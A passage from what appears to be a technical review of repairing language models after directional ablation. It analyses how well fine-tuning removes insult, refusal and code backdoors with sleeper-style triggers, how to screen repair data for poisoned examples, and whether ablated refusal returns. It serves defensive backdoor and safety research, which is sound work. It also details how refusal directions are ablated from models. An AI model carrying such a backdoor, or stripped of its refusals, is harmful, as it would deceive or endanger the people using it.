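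Repair examples should exercise the damaged skill in the way people will use it. For a loss in mathematics, that means worked solutions with correct final answers. When DPO failed to improve the GSM8K score, Hugging Face's post similarly suggested adding more mathematics examples to the mix. The training set should also include some examples of undamaged skills and exclude all benchmark questions.

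### Which backdoors the training removed

The effect of these two baselines varied greatly between backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each baseline. Before training, the ASR was at least 97.5% in every model.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Gemma, clean SFT | Gemma, Overwrite SFT | Qwen, clean SFT | Qwen, Overwrite SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadNet | 22.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
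| Insult | Sleeper | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal | BadNet | 100.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | Sleeper | 100.0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Code | BadNet | 98.0% | 84.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% |
| Code | Sleeper | 95.0% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 90.0% |

Clean SFT mostly removed the insult backdoors but barely affected the others. The difference may come from the training data. Kim and colleagues trained each insult backdoor on 1,000 examples, each refusal backdoor on 3,000 and each code backdoor on 2,000. The two larger sets also included prompts that contained the trigger but should not produce the target behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with an ordinary refusal. These examples may have tied the behaviour more closely to its intended conditions, so that training on other prompts affected it less.

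Clean training looked more effective in earlier work. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors that made models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters misclassify text containing a trigger word. As few as 500 steps of ordinary next-word training on web text removed the backdoor, however long the attacker had trained it in. Kim's baselines took roughly an eighth as many steps. The attack also penalized moving far from the original weights, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove. Either difference could explain why the result differs from Kim's, so it is a poor guide to how newer chat models respond to a short repair run.

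Overwrite SFT removed the refusal backdoors almost completely but left the code backdoors largely working. This is probably because the code backdoor requires both the trigger and a request for code, and the Alpaca prompts did not meet both conditions, though this is an inference. The model already gave ordinary answers to triggered general-purpose prompts, so training it on such answers would have done little to change its response to triggered coding requests.

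The KL divergences fit this explanation. On triggered prompts, Overwrite SFT moved the code-backdoor models by only 0.05 to 0.07 nats per token, about the same as on clean prompts. NEEDLE, which did remove the backdoor, moved them by 0.75 to 0.85.

A repair set for a model with a code backdoor would therefore need triggered coding requests paired with clean code. More generally, the added prompts should meet every condition for activating the backdoor, not just contain the trigger. A developer can write such prompts only if they know the trigger and have a good idea of those conditions. Kim and colleagues did not test Overwrite SFT with coding prompts.

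### Keeping the edit in place

Repair training can partly undo an ablation by changing the same matrices. Let d be the ablated direction, let W′ be an ablated matrix, so that dᵀW′ = 0, and let U be the change that one training step makes to W′. The matrix stays unable to write along d only if dᵀU = 0, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Constraining each update to meet this condition prevents training from undoing the ablation in these matrices.

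To see why, consider the gradient from a single token. If z is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, the gradient with respect to the matrix is gzᵀ. Its component along d is

dᵀ(gzᵀ) = (dᵀg) zᵀ

For an active input, the gradient's component along d is zero only if moving the output slightly along d would leave the loss unchanged. Such a move usually does change the loss, because ablation leaves most of the later weights that read d in place. Training then pushes the weights to write along d again.

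In the two-dimensional example from the first section, d = (1, 0) and a later layer applies weights (2, 1). After ablation, the output for the arithmetic input is (0, 4), which gives a reading of 4 instead of the original model's 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the output is g = −2 × (2, 1) = (−4, −2), and a step of size 0.1 changes the output from (0, 4) to (0.4, 4.2). The reading rises to 2 × 0.4 + 4.2 = 5, and 0.8 of that one-point gain comes from writing along d. If arithmetic had also slightly activated the trigger's input, the same step would have begun to restore the trigger's output along d.

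Real updates also have a component along the ablated direction, d. Glass and colleagues projected each model's total training update onto d and divided the projection's size by that of the original matrix's projection onto d. This ratio averaged 1.21%, compared with 0.55% for random directions. For refusal-ablated models after SFT, it was 2.13%. These updates changed the weights along d but mostly did not restore their original pattern.

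The constraint removes that component from every update:

U → (I − ddᵀ) U

Because d has unit length, dᵀ(I − ddᵀ)U = dᵀU − dᵀU = 0. Projected steps therefore leave dᵀW′ at zero, however many are taken. In the example, the projected step changes the output from (0, 4) to (0, 4.2), and the reading rises only to 4.2. Further steps can still bring it to 6, but the repair is slower because they can't use d.

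The projection has to come after the optimiser computes its step. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers, rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can turn a gradient perpendicular to d into an update with a component along d. Weight decay doesn't restore that component, because it only shrinks the whole matrix. If the ablation subtracted only a fraction of the component along d, the projection should apply to the update and not to the weights, since projecting the weights would remove the rest of it.

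With a LoRA adapter, the update is the product BA, so requiring dᵀB = 0 ensures that dᵀBA = 0 for any A. Adapters normally start with B = 0, which meets this condition, and the developer can maintain it by projecting d out of B after each step. The constraint removes only one output dimension out of thousands. If the direction varies by layer, as in NEEDLE, each edited matrix needs its own direction.

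The same idea extends to several directions. If Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace, the update (I − QQᵀ)U leaves the matrix's output along all those directions unchanged for any input. This would protect refusal during a mathematics repair. It would be the wrong choice if the ablation had already weakened refusal, because it would also restrict the training that could restore refusal.

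Some architectures complicate the constraint. Qwen adds each MLP's output directly to the residual stream, but Gemma first normalises it with RMSNorm, as Kim and colleagues note. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, so an output perpendicular to d may no longer be perpendicular afterwards. If γ is the vector of these factors, the condition becomes (γ ⊙ d)ᵀU = 0, where ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The ablation has to use the same adjusted direction, and the developer should freeze γ during the repair.

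A brief search of papers published since June 2025 found no test of this constraint in repair training, so it remains a derivation. The most similar method covered here is NEEDLE's correction for drift in the refusal signal, which has the form VC and meets the LoRA condition with V in place of B. But Kim and colleagues calculate it in one step by regression, without gradient training. They also cite GuardSpace, a fine-tuning method that projects adapter updates to keep the model's outputs on harmful prompts the same.

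Even if the constraint works as derived, it guarantees only that the constrained matrices do not write along d, so the model can still learn to produce the behaviour through other directions. Glass and colleagues found that refusal could return with the edit almost intact, which suggests that protecting the edit may do little to stop the behaviour from returning.

Coalson and Hong showed that a model can learn to refuse even under a much stricter constraint. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests while removing known refusal directions from its activations at every layer and token, and it learned to refuse without them. They repeated this on Llama3-8B until they had found ten directions. When they removed all ten at once, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose only from 0% to 1%. Their data deliberately rewarded refusal, so we can't infer much from this result about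 training on clean data. But it suggests that the constraint can't make up for training data that rewards the removed behaviour.

### How much to train

The published runs differ too much to support a recommended setting. In the table, the first row is Kim and colleagues' clean SFT, the second is the repair in Hugging Face's post, and the last two are Glass and colleagues' runs. In the final row, a separate reward model scored the responses, and training raised those scores.

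| Run | Weights trained | Learning rate | Updates | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT, no ablation | LoRA, rank 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About 60 | 100 examples, five passes |
| DPO after refusal ablation | LoRA, rank 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Roughly 800 | About 40,000 pairs, one pass |
| SFT after refusal ablation | All | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 | 262,144 examples |
| Reinforcement learning after refusal ablation | All | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 420 | 256 prompts per update |

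Even a few updates can change a model substantially. Averaged over the insult and refusal backdoors, clean SFT shifted outputs on clean prompts by a KL divergence of 0.54 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen, compared with 0.03 and 0.11 for NEEDLE's edits. A repair run with the same settings could therefore change the model several times more than the ablation did. The measurement used Alpaca prompts, so part of the shift is the model adopting Alpaca's style.

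A short run of CROW, another of Kim's baselines, caused an average relative capability loss of 14.8% on Gemma. It used the same 100 examples, but with a learning rate five times higher and a penalty that encourages successive layers to have similar activations. Because the learning rate and the penalty both changed, the result doesn't show which one caused the loss.

It seems sensible to start with a low learning rate, save the model at regular intervals, and test each saved version for both the damaged skill and the backdoor. The developer can stop once the skill is within measurement noise of its level before ablation. The training loss doesn't show when to stop, because it may keep falling as the model learns the style of the examples.

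The choice between LoRA and full-parameter training seems to make little difference to safety. An adapter can add new behaviour even if it leaves the edit in place. Coalson and Hong repeated their refusal training on two models with rank-128 adapters (about 5% of the parameters). Jailbreak success and benchmark accuracy were within about 0.6 points of the full-parameter results. These adapters were much larger than the rank-8 one in Kim's baselines, so the finding may not hold for small adapters.

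An adapter has the advantage that the developer can remove it if the backdoor returns, but this works only if the adapter is new. In their baselines, Kim and colleagues continued training the adapter that contained the backdoor, so removing it would have discarded both the repair and the backdoor. Storing the frozen weights at lower precision, as the DPO repair did, brings a separate risk, because rounding can give them a small component along d that projecting the updates does not remove.

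### Screening the data

The most obvious hazard is poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the target response. A developer who has ablated a known backdoor can search the data for both strings and discard any match. This is worth doing even with data from a reputable source. Kim and colleagues took coding prompts from Hubinger and colleagues' research on backdoors and had to remove the year-based triggers from them.

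Searching for a known trigger won't find examples of a different backdoor, so the origin of the data matters too. Kandpal and colleagues point out that text from Wikipedia and published books is harder to poison than uncurated web text, and training on it removed the backdoors in their experiments about as well. Such text may help repair general language ability, but it contains few worked solutions or examples of following instructions.

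Examples of the target behaviour without the trigger are easier to miss. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the examples in OpenOrca, the instruction dataset they used for SFT, are refusals, which is about 260 in a sample of 262,144. They suspect that these few examples caused refusal to return, but they did not test this by varying the number. For the code backdoor, the equivalent would be programs with a secret key written directly into the code. A search for the exact target line would miss these programs, and it is unclear whether they could help revive the backdoor.

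Keyword lists are a reasonable first filter for such examples. Glass and colleagues compared a list of 22 refusal phrases with a language model's judgement on 3,000 responses, and the two agreed on 92.4%. Most of the disagreements were answers that gave a warning and then complied, which the list counted as refusals. Losing a few good examples this way does little harm. But some lists are too broad for long answers. The one Kim and colleagues used to score the refusal backdoor includes "will not" and "I do not", which would match a lot of ordinary prose.

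Removing every refusal from the data could weaken the model's safety. Clean SFT raised the harmful-response rate in all four models with code backdoors, by 2.0 to 14.8 points. Unless the ablation was meant to remove refusal, the repair data should include harmful requests with suitable refusals.

This is harder when the backdoor's target is itself a refusal, because the examples that protect safety resemble the target. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when building these backdoors because the original training data made the models give the target refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. They added harmful requests with ordinary refusals, both with and without the trigger, and harmless requests with normal answers. A repair set could include the same kinds of examples, plus triggered harmless requests with normal answers, so that its examples of when to refuse do not depend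 on the trigger.

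## How much capability comes back

The usual way to express the success of a repair is the capability recovery fraction, the part of the benchmark loss from ablation that repair training wins back:

F = (R − A) / (O − A)

The fraction of the lost score that repair recovers is F = (R − A)/(O − A), where O is the original model's score, A is the ablated model's and R is the repaired model's. If ablation cuts a score from 70 to 60 and repair raises it to 68, F is 8/10, or 0.8. A value of 0 means training recovered none of the lost score, and 1 means the score returned to its original level.

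The fraction can be wildly misleading when the loss is tiny. NEEDLE lowered the average benchmark score of one of Kim and colleagues' Gemma models from 62.51 to 62.44. Clean fine-tuning of the same backdoored model, with no ablation, raised the score to 64.71. Kim and colleagues did not train the ablated model, but suppose that someone had and that it had also reached 64.71. Then

F = (64.71 − 62.44) / (62.51 − 62.44) = 2.27 / 0.07 ≈ 32

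In this hypothetical example, the model would appear to have recovered 32 times the capability it lost, although it had lost almost none. The problem would probably be common. Averaged over six backdoors, clean fine-tuning raised capability by 0.77% on Gemma and 2.00% on Qwen, which is more than NEEDLE lowered it on either model.

Even a real loss gives only a rough fraction. If the three scores have independent errors of the same size s, and the loss is L = O − A, the standard error of F is approximately

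(s / L) · √(2(1 − F + F²))

If a repair recovers all the lost capability, the standard error of F, the fraction recovered, is about 1.4 s/L, where s is the standard error of each model's score and L is the loss from ablation. On GSM8K, s is about 1.3 points, so a 5-point loss gives a standard error of 0.37, and a measured F of 1 would be compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 1.7. For the 18.8-point loss that Young found in a Yi model, the standard error would be only 0.1. Comparing the models question by question would reduce both standard errors.

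*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which studies how to repair damage from fine-tuning, limits each benchmark's "% healed" to between 0 and 100 before averaging. This stops a benchmark with a tiny loss from dominating the average, but it would count the 32 above as a perfect recovery. It is safer to report all three scores in points and calculate the fraction only for losses that clearly exceed the noise.

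### Training the original model too

The fraction reached 32 because it counts everything the model learns from the training as repair. To correct for this, a developer can give the same training to a copy of the model from just before ablation and compare the two trained models.

Let O′ be the original model's score after this training. The difference O′ − O is what the training adds to an undamaged model. The difference O′ − R is the cost of ablation that repair did not remove. The recovery fraction mixes the two:

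F = 1 − (O′ − R)/(O − A) + (O′ − O)/(O − A)

In the Gemma example, O′ and R are both 64.71, so the second term is zero. The third term is 2.20/0.07, or about 31, which accounts for all of the apparent recovery beyond 1. The gap O′ − R is the most useful figure here because it doesn't involve dividing by a tiny loss.

The control is just as useful when the training does harm. Clean fine-tuning cut the GSM8K score of another of Kim's Gemma models from 75.59% to 66.72%. Suppose an ablated copy of that model had started at 75% and also finished at 66.72%. Its recovery fraction would be about −14, but the gap between the two trained models would be zero. The training data would have caused the drop, so a gentler ablation would not help.

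For a fair comparison, the ablated model and the original need the same examples in the same order, the same settings and the same number of updates. If the developer stops the repair early because the ablated model's scores look good, the original's training has to stop at the same point. The gap between the two models can also vary with the random seed, so it's worth repeating both runs with several seeds.

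Glass and colleagues used this kind of control to study an edit that shortens a model's answers. When asked to be brief, their five models averaged 107.8 tokens before the edit and 60.7 after it, a gap of 47.1 tokens. The same further reinforcement learning then shortened the edited models' answers to 59.4 tokens and the unedited models' answers to 95.9, which narrowed the gap to 36.5. By this measure, the edit kept about 77% of its effect. Without the control, it would have seemed to keep all of it. The gap may have narrowed simply because answers that are already short have less room to shrink.

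### Two repairs from 2024

Maxime Labonne, who wrote Hugging Face's post on healing an ablated model, published scores for a model before ablation, after ablation and after repair. He started with Daredevil-8B, which he had made by merging the weights of nine models derived from Llama 3 8B to get a high MMLU score. He ablated its refusal direction, then repaired the model with preference tuning (DPO) on the public dataset orpo-dpo-mix-40k.

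The LoRA adapter covered every linear layer, with the frozen weights stored at 4-bit precision. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 100 updates and then declined. The run took 6 hours and 45 minutes on six GPUs.

The Hugging Face model pages for *Daredevil-8B* (2024) and *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, the repaired model, give results on four sets of tests, including AGIEval (questions from human exams), GPT4All (mostly common-sense reasoning) and Bigbench (a range of reasoning tasks). The recovery fractions below are calculated from those scores.

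| Benchmark | Original | Ablated | After DPO | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 | 0.52 |
| GPT4All | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 | 1.42 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 | 1.20 |
| Bigbench | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 | 1.05 |
| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 | 1.00 |

The average score returned to exactly its level before ablation, but only because gains on other benchmarks made up for AGIEval, where the model recovered about half its loss. None of the four losses exceeded 1.6 points, so all of them could be noise, and the fractions recovered are weak evidence of how well DPO repairs real damage.

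Labonne also ran the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and reports that DPO recovered most of the loss there but did not improve the score on GSM8K, the mathematics test. The repaired model scored 71.80% on GSM8K, compared with 73.54% for the original. That gap is only about one standard error if the scores are independent, so it could be chance. On the other five tests, the repaired model scored between 0.14 points below the original and 0.55 points above it.

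Labonne repeated the repair with the same preference data on a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that another developer, FailSpy, had ablated. Hugging Face's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-dpomix* lists the scores.

| Benchmark | Original | Ablated | After DPO | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 41.22 | 40.23 | 41.60 | 1.38 |
| GPT4All | 69.86 | 69.50 | 69.95 | 1.25 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.65 | 52.44 | 54.22 | −2.25 |
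| Bigbench | 42.64 | 42.69 | 43.26 | −11.40 |
| Average | 51.34 | 51.21 | 52.26 | 8.08 |

The repaired model beat the original on all four benchmarks, yet two of its fractions are negative. Ablation had slightly raised those two scores, so there was no loss to recover and the denominator is negative. The average has the same problem as the Gemma example. The loss was only 0.13 points, so a gain of 1.05 points comes out at about eight times the loss.

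Labonne did not give either original model the same DPO training as a control, but comparing his two repairs gives some idea of what that might have shown. DPO raised the average by 0.81 points in Daredevil and 1.05 in Llama, although ablation had lowered Daredevil's average six times as much as Llama's. TruthfulQA rose by 1.89 points in Daredevil, where ablation had lowered it, and by 1.78 in Llama, where ablation had raised it. Bigbench rose by 0.63 points in Daredevil and 0.57 in Llama.

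This preference data seems likely to raise these scores in Llama 3 models whether or not they are damaged. If the training had mainly repaired damage, the gains should have been larger where the damage was larger. This reading is tentative because the differences between the two models are small and the two runs may have used different settings. One practitioner did both repairs, on 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, and both followed the ablation of refusal, not of a backdoor.

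### Comparison with layer pruning

Layer pruning removes much more capability than directional ablation, so recovery is easier to measure. In Gromov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, question answering recovered much less than next-token prediction. More recent work has found an even larger shortfall in tasks where the model must write out a solution.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several open models, then fine-tuned them with LoRA on a single GPU to recover performance. They compared training on the answers in public instruction datasets with training on answers the unpruned model wrote to the same prompts.

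Training Llama-3.1-8B on its own answers to Alpaca prompts brought performance on classification benchmarks, where the model chooses between supplied answers, to 91.4% of the original level, 25.9 points higher than training on Alpaca's answers did. On tasks that required the model to write a solution, training on its own answers brought performance to only 63.4% of the original level.

These percentages are repaired scores divided by original scores, which usually gives a higher figure than the recovery fraction. Suppose a model falls from 70% to 30% on a four-choice test, where guessing would score 25%, and then recovers to 64%. Its repaired score is 91% of the original, but it has regained only 85% of what it lost.

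Training on the original model's own answers also makes the results easier to interpret. The original model should have little to learn from text it wrote, so a rise in the pruned model's score is less likely to come from new learning.

Shrestha and colleagues then tested the repair under more favourable conditions by training all the weights on GSM8K's own training questions, again with answers from the unpruned model. The table shows the results on GSM8K's test questions.

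| Model | Original | Pruned | Repaired | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 0.72 |

Mistral did worse, reaching 11.3% compared with 46.1% before pruning, so its recovery fraction was at most 0.25. Much longer training may not restore full performance either. Minitron, a released model with half its layers removed, was further trained on about 94 billion tokens. Even after Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it again, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half of its baseline. Minitron differs from their own models in several ways, so they treat this result as only suggestive.

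Shrestha and colleagues ran another test that helps explain why mathematics is so hard to restore. They removed one layer at a time from Llama and asked for the first token of the answer to 200 simple sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a layer near the middle substantially lowered accuracy, even though the model had to produce only one token. Without certain layers, models also failed to close their parentheses when writing code. The removed layers evidently did calculations that the remaining layers could not immediately take over.

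Directional ablation removes far less from a model than deleting layers does. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096. Fully ablating one direction in it removes one number for each input to each edited matrix, or about 0.7 million numbers in total. Deleting eight layers removes roughly 1.7 billion weights.

More importantly, every layer is still there after ablation. Each one performs nearly the same calculation as before, with only one of the 4,096 dimensions of its output missing. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, changing a single weight was enough to restore arithmetic. After pruning, however, training has to rebuild the missing calculations in layers that were doing something else.

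Ablating an arbitrary direction seems to do very little damage. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Ablating a random direction changed the score by at most 0.6 points. Ablating the refusal direction lowered it by 2.1 points in one model and changed it by 0.7 or less in the other five. The damage therefore probably depends on what the direction carries, not on the loss of a dimension as such. But these questions required only single-letter answers, so the test could not have detected a failure in longer solutions like the one Young found in Yi.

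Ablation damage is probably easier to repair than pruning damage, but the losses Labonne reported were too small to test this. A much better test would be to retrain Young's damaged Yi model, or the Gemma-4-31B model that lost 53 points on HumanEval, and give the unablated original the same training.

### What a higher score can mean

A repaired model's score may rise because training restored the old ability, taught a new one, or changed how the model presents its answers.

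A change in how a model answers can look like lost ability. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), an ablated Qwen-2.5 model almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, but it could still classify harmful situations correctly in a multiple-choice test. Its yes-or-no answers were a poor measure of its ability to recognise harm, and repair training could raise its score on such questions just by making it say "yes" more often.

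*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives an example of DPO changing the form of answers in both helpful and harmful ways. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 20.52 points, to 48.99, and DPO raised it to 59.18, a recovery fraction of 0.50. Across 31,126 benchmark answers, the share that reached the length limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%, so some of the recovery may have come from the model finishing more of its answers. The paper attributes the original loss to a failure of reasoning, not to lost knowledge.

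But DPO also made the model less likely to follow the test's instructions. The prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen answer, and the scoring program looked for it at the start of the response, so a correct answer that began with an explanation could be marked wrong. The model followed the required format 99% of the time before supervised fine-tuning, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, a larger model's score fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, or ten questions, and 29 of its responses did not begin with an answer letter.

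Format effects are fairly easy to check. At each stage, the developer can count the answers the scoring program could not read and those that ran out of space. They can also score the same questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the supplied answers. If the written answers improve but these probabilities don't, format is a likely explanation. For mathematics, one-token sums like those of Shrestha and colleagues can test calculation without a written solution.

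It is harder to tell restored ability from new learning, even with a matched control. Training on worked solutions might teach the original model nothing, because it can already solve the problems, but teach the ablated model a new way to solve them. The two models would then finish with the same score, just as they would if training had restored the old mechanism.

Testing the repaired model on problems unlike the repair examples can help show whether the old ability has returned or the model has learned something narrower. If the old ability has returned, the model should improve across the whole range of problems the original could solve, rather than mostly on those that resemble the repair examples. Broad new learning would still be hard to distinguish from restoration with this test.

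Someone who only wants the model to do mathematics may not care whether training revived the old mechanism. It matters more when the ablation also suppressed a backdoor, because reviving that mechanism may restore parts that the backdoor also uses.

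## Whether the ablated behaviour returns under ordinary fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues (accepted at EMNLP 2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether an ablated behaviour returns. They found that supervised fine-tuning brought back most of the refusals in five ablated models, while a run of reinforcement learning brought back almost none. They did not test backdoors or try to repair lost capability, but repair also involves training a model further after ablation.

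### Five models, two edits and two training runs

Glass and colleagues used three Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, SOLAR-10.7B and Qwen3-14B. They removed the refusal direction completely from the Llama models and subtracted a fraction of it, varying by layer, from SOLAR and Qwen. They chose the fractions with an automatic search that balanced fewer refusals against low KL divergence on harmless prompts. The refusal rate is the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model declined to answer, as judged by another language model.

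A second edit made answers shorter. It strengthens a direction associated with brevity instead of removing it, using

W′ = W + a · d dᵀW

where a sets the strength. They measured its effect as the average length of answers to 300 prompts that asked for a very brief response.

Comparing the two edits helps show whether training weakens any edit or mainly those that the training data counteracts. The SFT data included refusals, which directly counteract the ablation of refusal, but few examples that specifically discouraged short answers.

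Both kinds of training changed all the weights. SFT used OpenOrca, and the reinforcement learning used PPO with prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

### How much of the ablation survived

Preservation is the part of an edit's effect that survives further training. For refusal it is

P = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_ablated)

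where each R is a refusal rate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of harmful prompts originally, 1% after ablation and 51% after SFT, so

P = (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

SFT therefore left a little under half of the ablation's effect. A negative value means the trained model refuses more often than the original did.

| Model | Original | Ablated | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | P, SFT | P, reinforcement learning |
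|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Refusal rose substantially in every model after SFT, but the amount varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for preservation was 0.46 to 0.66 in Llama-3-8B and −0.20 to 0.10 in SOLAR, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of the difference could come from randomness in training, which Glass and colleagues did not measure for SFT. They repeated only one condition, reinforcement learning on the ablated Qwen model, and its refusal rate ranged from 13% to 16% over five runs.

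SFT raised the average refusal rate of the unedited models only from 90% to 94%, and four of the five changed by 3 percentage points or less. The large rise in the ablated models was therefore a return towards their old behaviour rather than a general effect of this training.

SOLAR is the exception. SFT raised its refusal rate from 60% to 79% even without the ablation. After SFT, the ablated model refused 62% of the time, 17 points less than the unablated one. The gap before training was 56 points, so about 30% of the ablation's effect survived by this comparison, whereas the preservation score suggests that none did. Making the same correction for all five models raises the average preservation score from 0.31 to 0.38. The ablation therefore lasted somewhat better than the uncorrected average suggests, but training still removed well over half of its effect.

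### Why the two training runs had different results

Glass and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how strongly each run rewarded refusal. SFT trained the models to reproduce roughly 260 written refusals. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own responses to the dataset's prompts. An ablated model seldom refuses, so there are few refusals to reward. If about 0.1% of the roughly 107,500 prompts were harmful, for example, a model that refused 6% of them would have written only six or seven refusals.

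The SFT and reinforcement learning runs used different data, and the SFT run had a learning rate ten times higher and more than twice as many updates. These results therefore don't show that SFT is generally riskier than reinforcement learning, and Glass and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

The brevity results fit their explanation only partly. Average preservation after SFT was 0.73, much higher than for refusal, as one would expect if the data opposed brevity less. But the average hides a split between the models:

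| Model | Original length (tokens) | After the edit | After SFT | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

Qwen's low score makes a small change look large, since its answers grew by only about 10 tokens. But SOLAR lost the whole effect, even though the data supposedly contained little that opposed it. SFT might have lengthened SOLAR's answers even without the edit, but Glass and colleagues published no SFT control for brevity.

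Qwen and SOLAR had the lowest preservation for both edits. The cause may lie in the models themselves, although five models are too few to be confident. The strength of the edit could explain the refusal result, because these were the only two models from which the edit removed just a fraction of the direction. But it is a less likely explanation for brevity, where all five models received the same kind of variable-strength edit.

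### What happened to the edited weights

Glass and colleagues used three measurements to check whether refusal returned because training had rebuilt the deleted part of the weights. If so, a developer could detect its return by inspecting the weights. Let W be the original weight matrix, W′ the ablated one, and U the total change that training made to W′.

Vector recovery compares how strongly the matrix can write along the ablated direction d at each stage:

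ρ = (‖dᵀ(W′ + U)‖ − ‖dᵀW′‖) / (‖dᵀW‖ − ‖dᵀW′‖)

It is 0 if that strength has not changed since the ablation and 1 if the strength is back to its original level. Because it compares only lengths, it would also rise if training made the model write along d in response to entirely different inputs.

The reversal fraction corrects for this by measuring how much of the edit training cancelled. If E = W′ − W is the edit, then

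rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies each entry of U by the matching entry of E and adds up the results. The last measurement is the cosine similarity between dᵀU, the pattern that training wrote along d, and dᵀW, the original pattern.

The running example has d = (1, 0), W = [[3, 1], [2, 4]] and W′ = [[0, 0], [2, 4]]. Suppose the first row of U is (0.1, −0.25). The second row doesn't affect any of the three measurements. The original pattern was (3, 1), which has length √10, or 3.162, and the new pattern has length √0.0725, or 0.269. The measurements are then

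ρ = 0.269 / 3.162 ≈ 0.085

cosine = (0.1 × 3 − 0.25 × 1) / (0.269 × 3.162) ≈ 0.059

rev = (0.1 × 3 − 0.25 × 1) / 10 = 0.005

The matrix can again write along d with 8.5% of its original strength, but training has reversed only 0.5% of the edit. Its output along d is 0.1 for the trigger's input, compared with 3 originally, and −0.25 for the arithmetic input, opposite in sign to the original value of 1.

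For full ablation of a single matrix, the reversal fraction always equals the vector recovery multiplied by the cosine. Write w for the original pattern dᵀW and a for the new pattern dᵀU. Ablation leaves dᵀW′ = 0, so ρ = ‖a‖/‖w‖. The edit is E = −d dᵀW, which gives ⟨U, E⟩ = −a·w and ‖E‖² = ‖w‖². Therefore

rev = (a·w)/‖w‖² = (‖a‖/‖w‖) × (a·w)/(‖a‖‖w‖) = ρ × cosine

In the example, 0.085 × 0.059 is about 0.005, so training can write noticeably along d while reversing very little of the edit.

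The measured values were smaller still:

| Edit and training | Average preservation | Average vector recovery | Average reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation, SFT | 0.31 | 1.02% | 0.27% |
| Refusal ablation, reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 0.53% | 0.04% |
| Brevity, SFT | 0.73 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Brevity, reinforcement learning | 1.03 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The largest reversal in any run was 0.79% of the edit, in SOLAR after refusal ablation and SFT, which was also the run in which the most refusal returned. In the six runs on fully ablated models, the cosine averaged 0.071. This is small, but a random pattern in a matrix with 4,096 inputs would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, positive or negative. Training therefore seems to have moved the weights slightly towards the original pattern, although it restored very little of it.

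Glass and colleagues also found no significant correlation between vector recovery and the return of the behaviour (0.23 over 20 runs). With that few runs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result doesn't establish that the two are unrelated. Fine-tuning reversed very little of the edit, which is stronger evidence that it did not restore refusal mainly by undoing the edit.

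A small reversal could still matter a lot if it were concentrated on the inputs that harmful prompts activate. Suppose 1,000 inputs to a matrix originally wrote equally along d, but harmful prompts activated only one of them. Restoring that input would fully restore what harmful prompts wrote along d, with a reversal fraction of only 0.1%. But vector recovery would be 3.2%, and no run exceeded 1.9%. By the same arithmetic, training could have restored at most about one input in 2,900. Such extreme concentration seems unlikely, but the published averages can't exclude it in individual layers.

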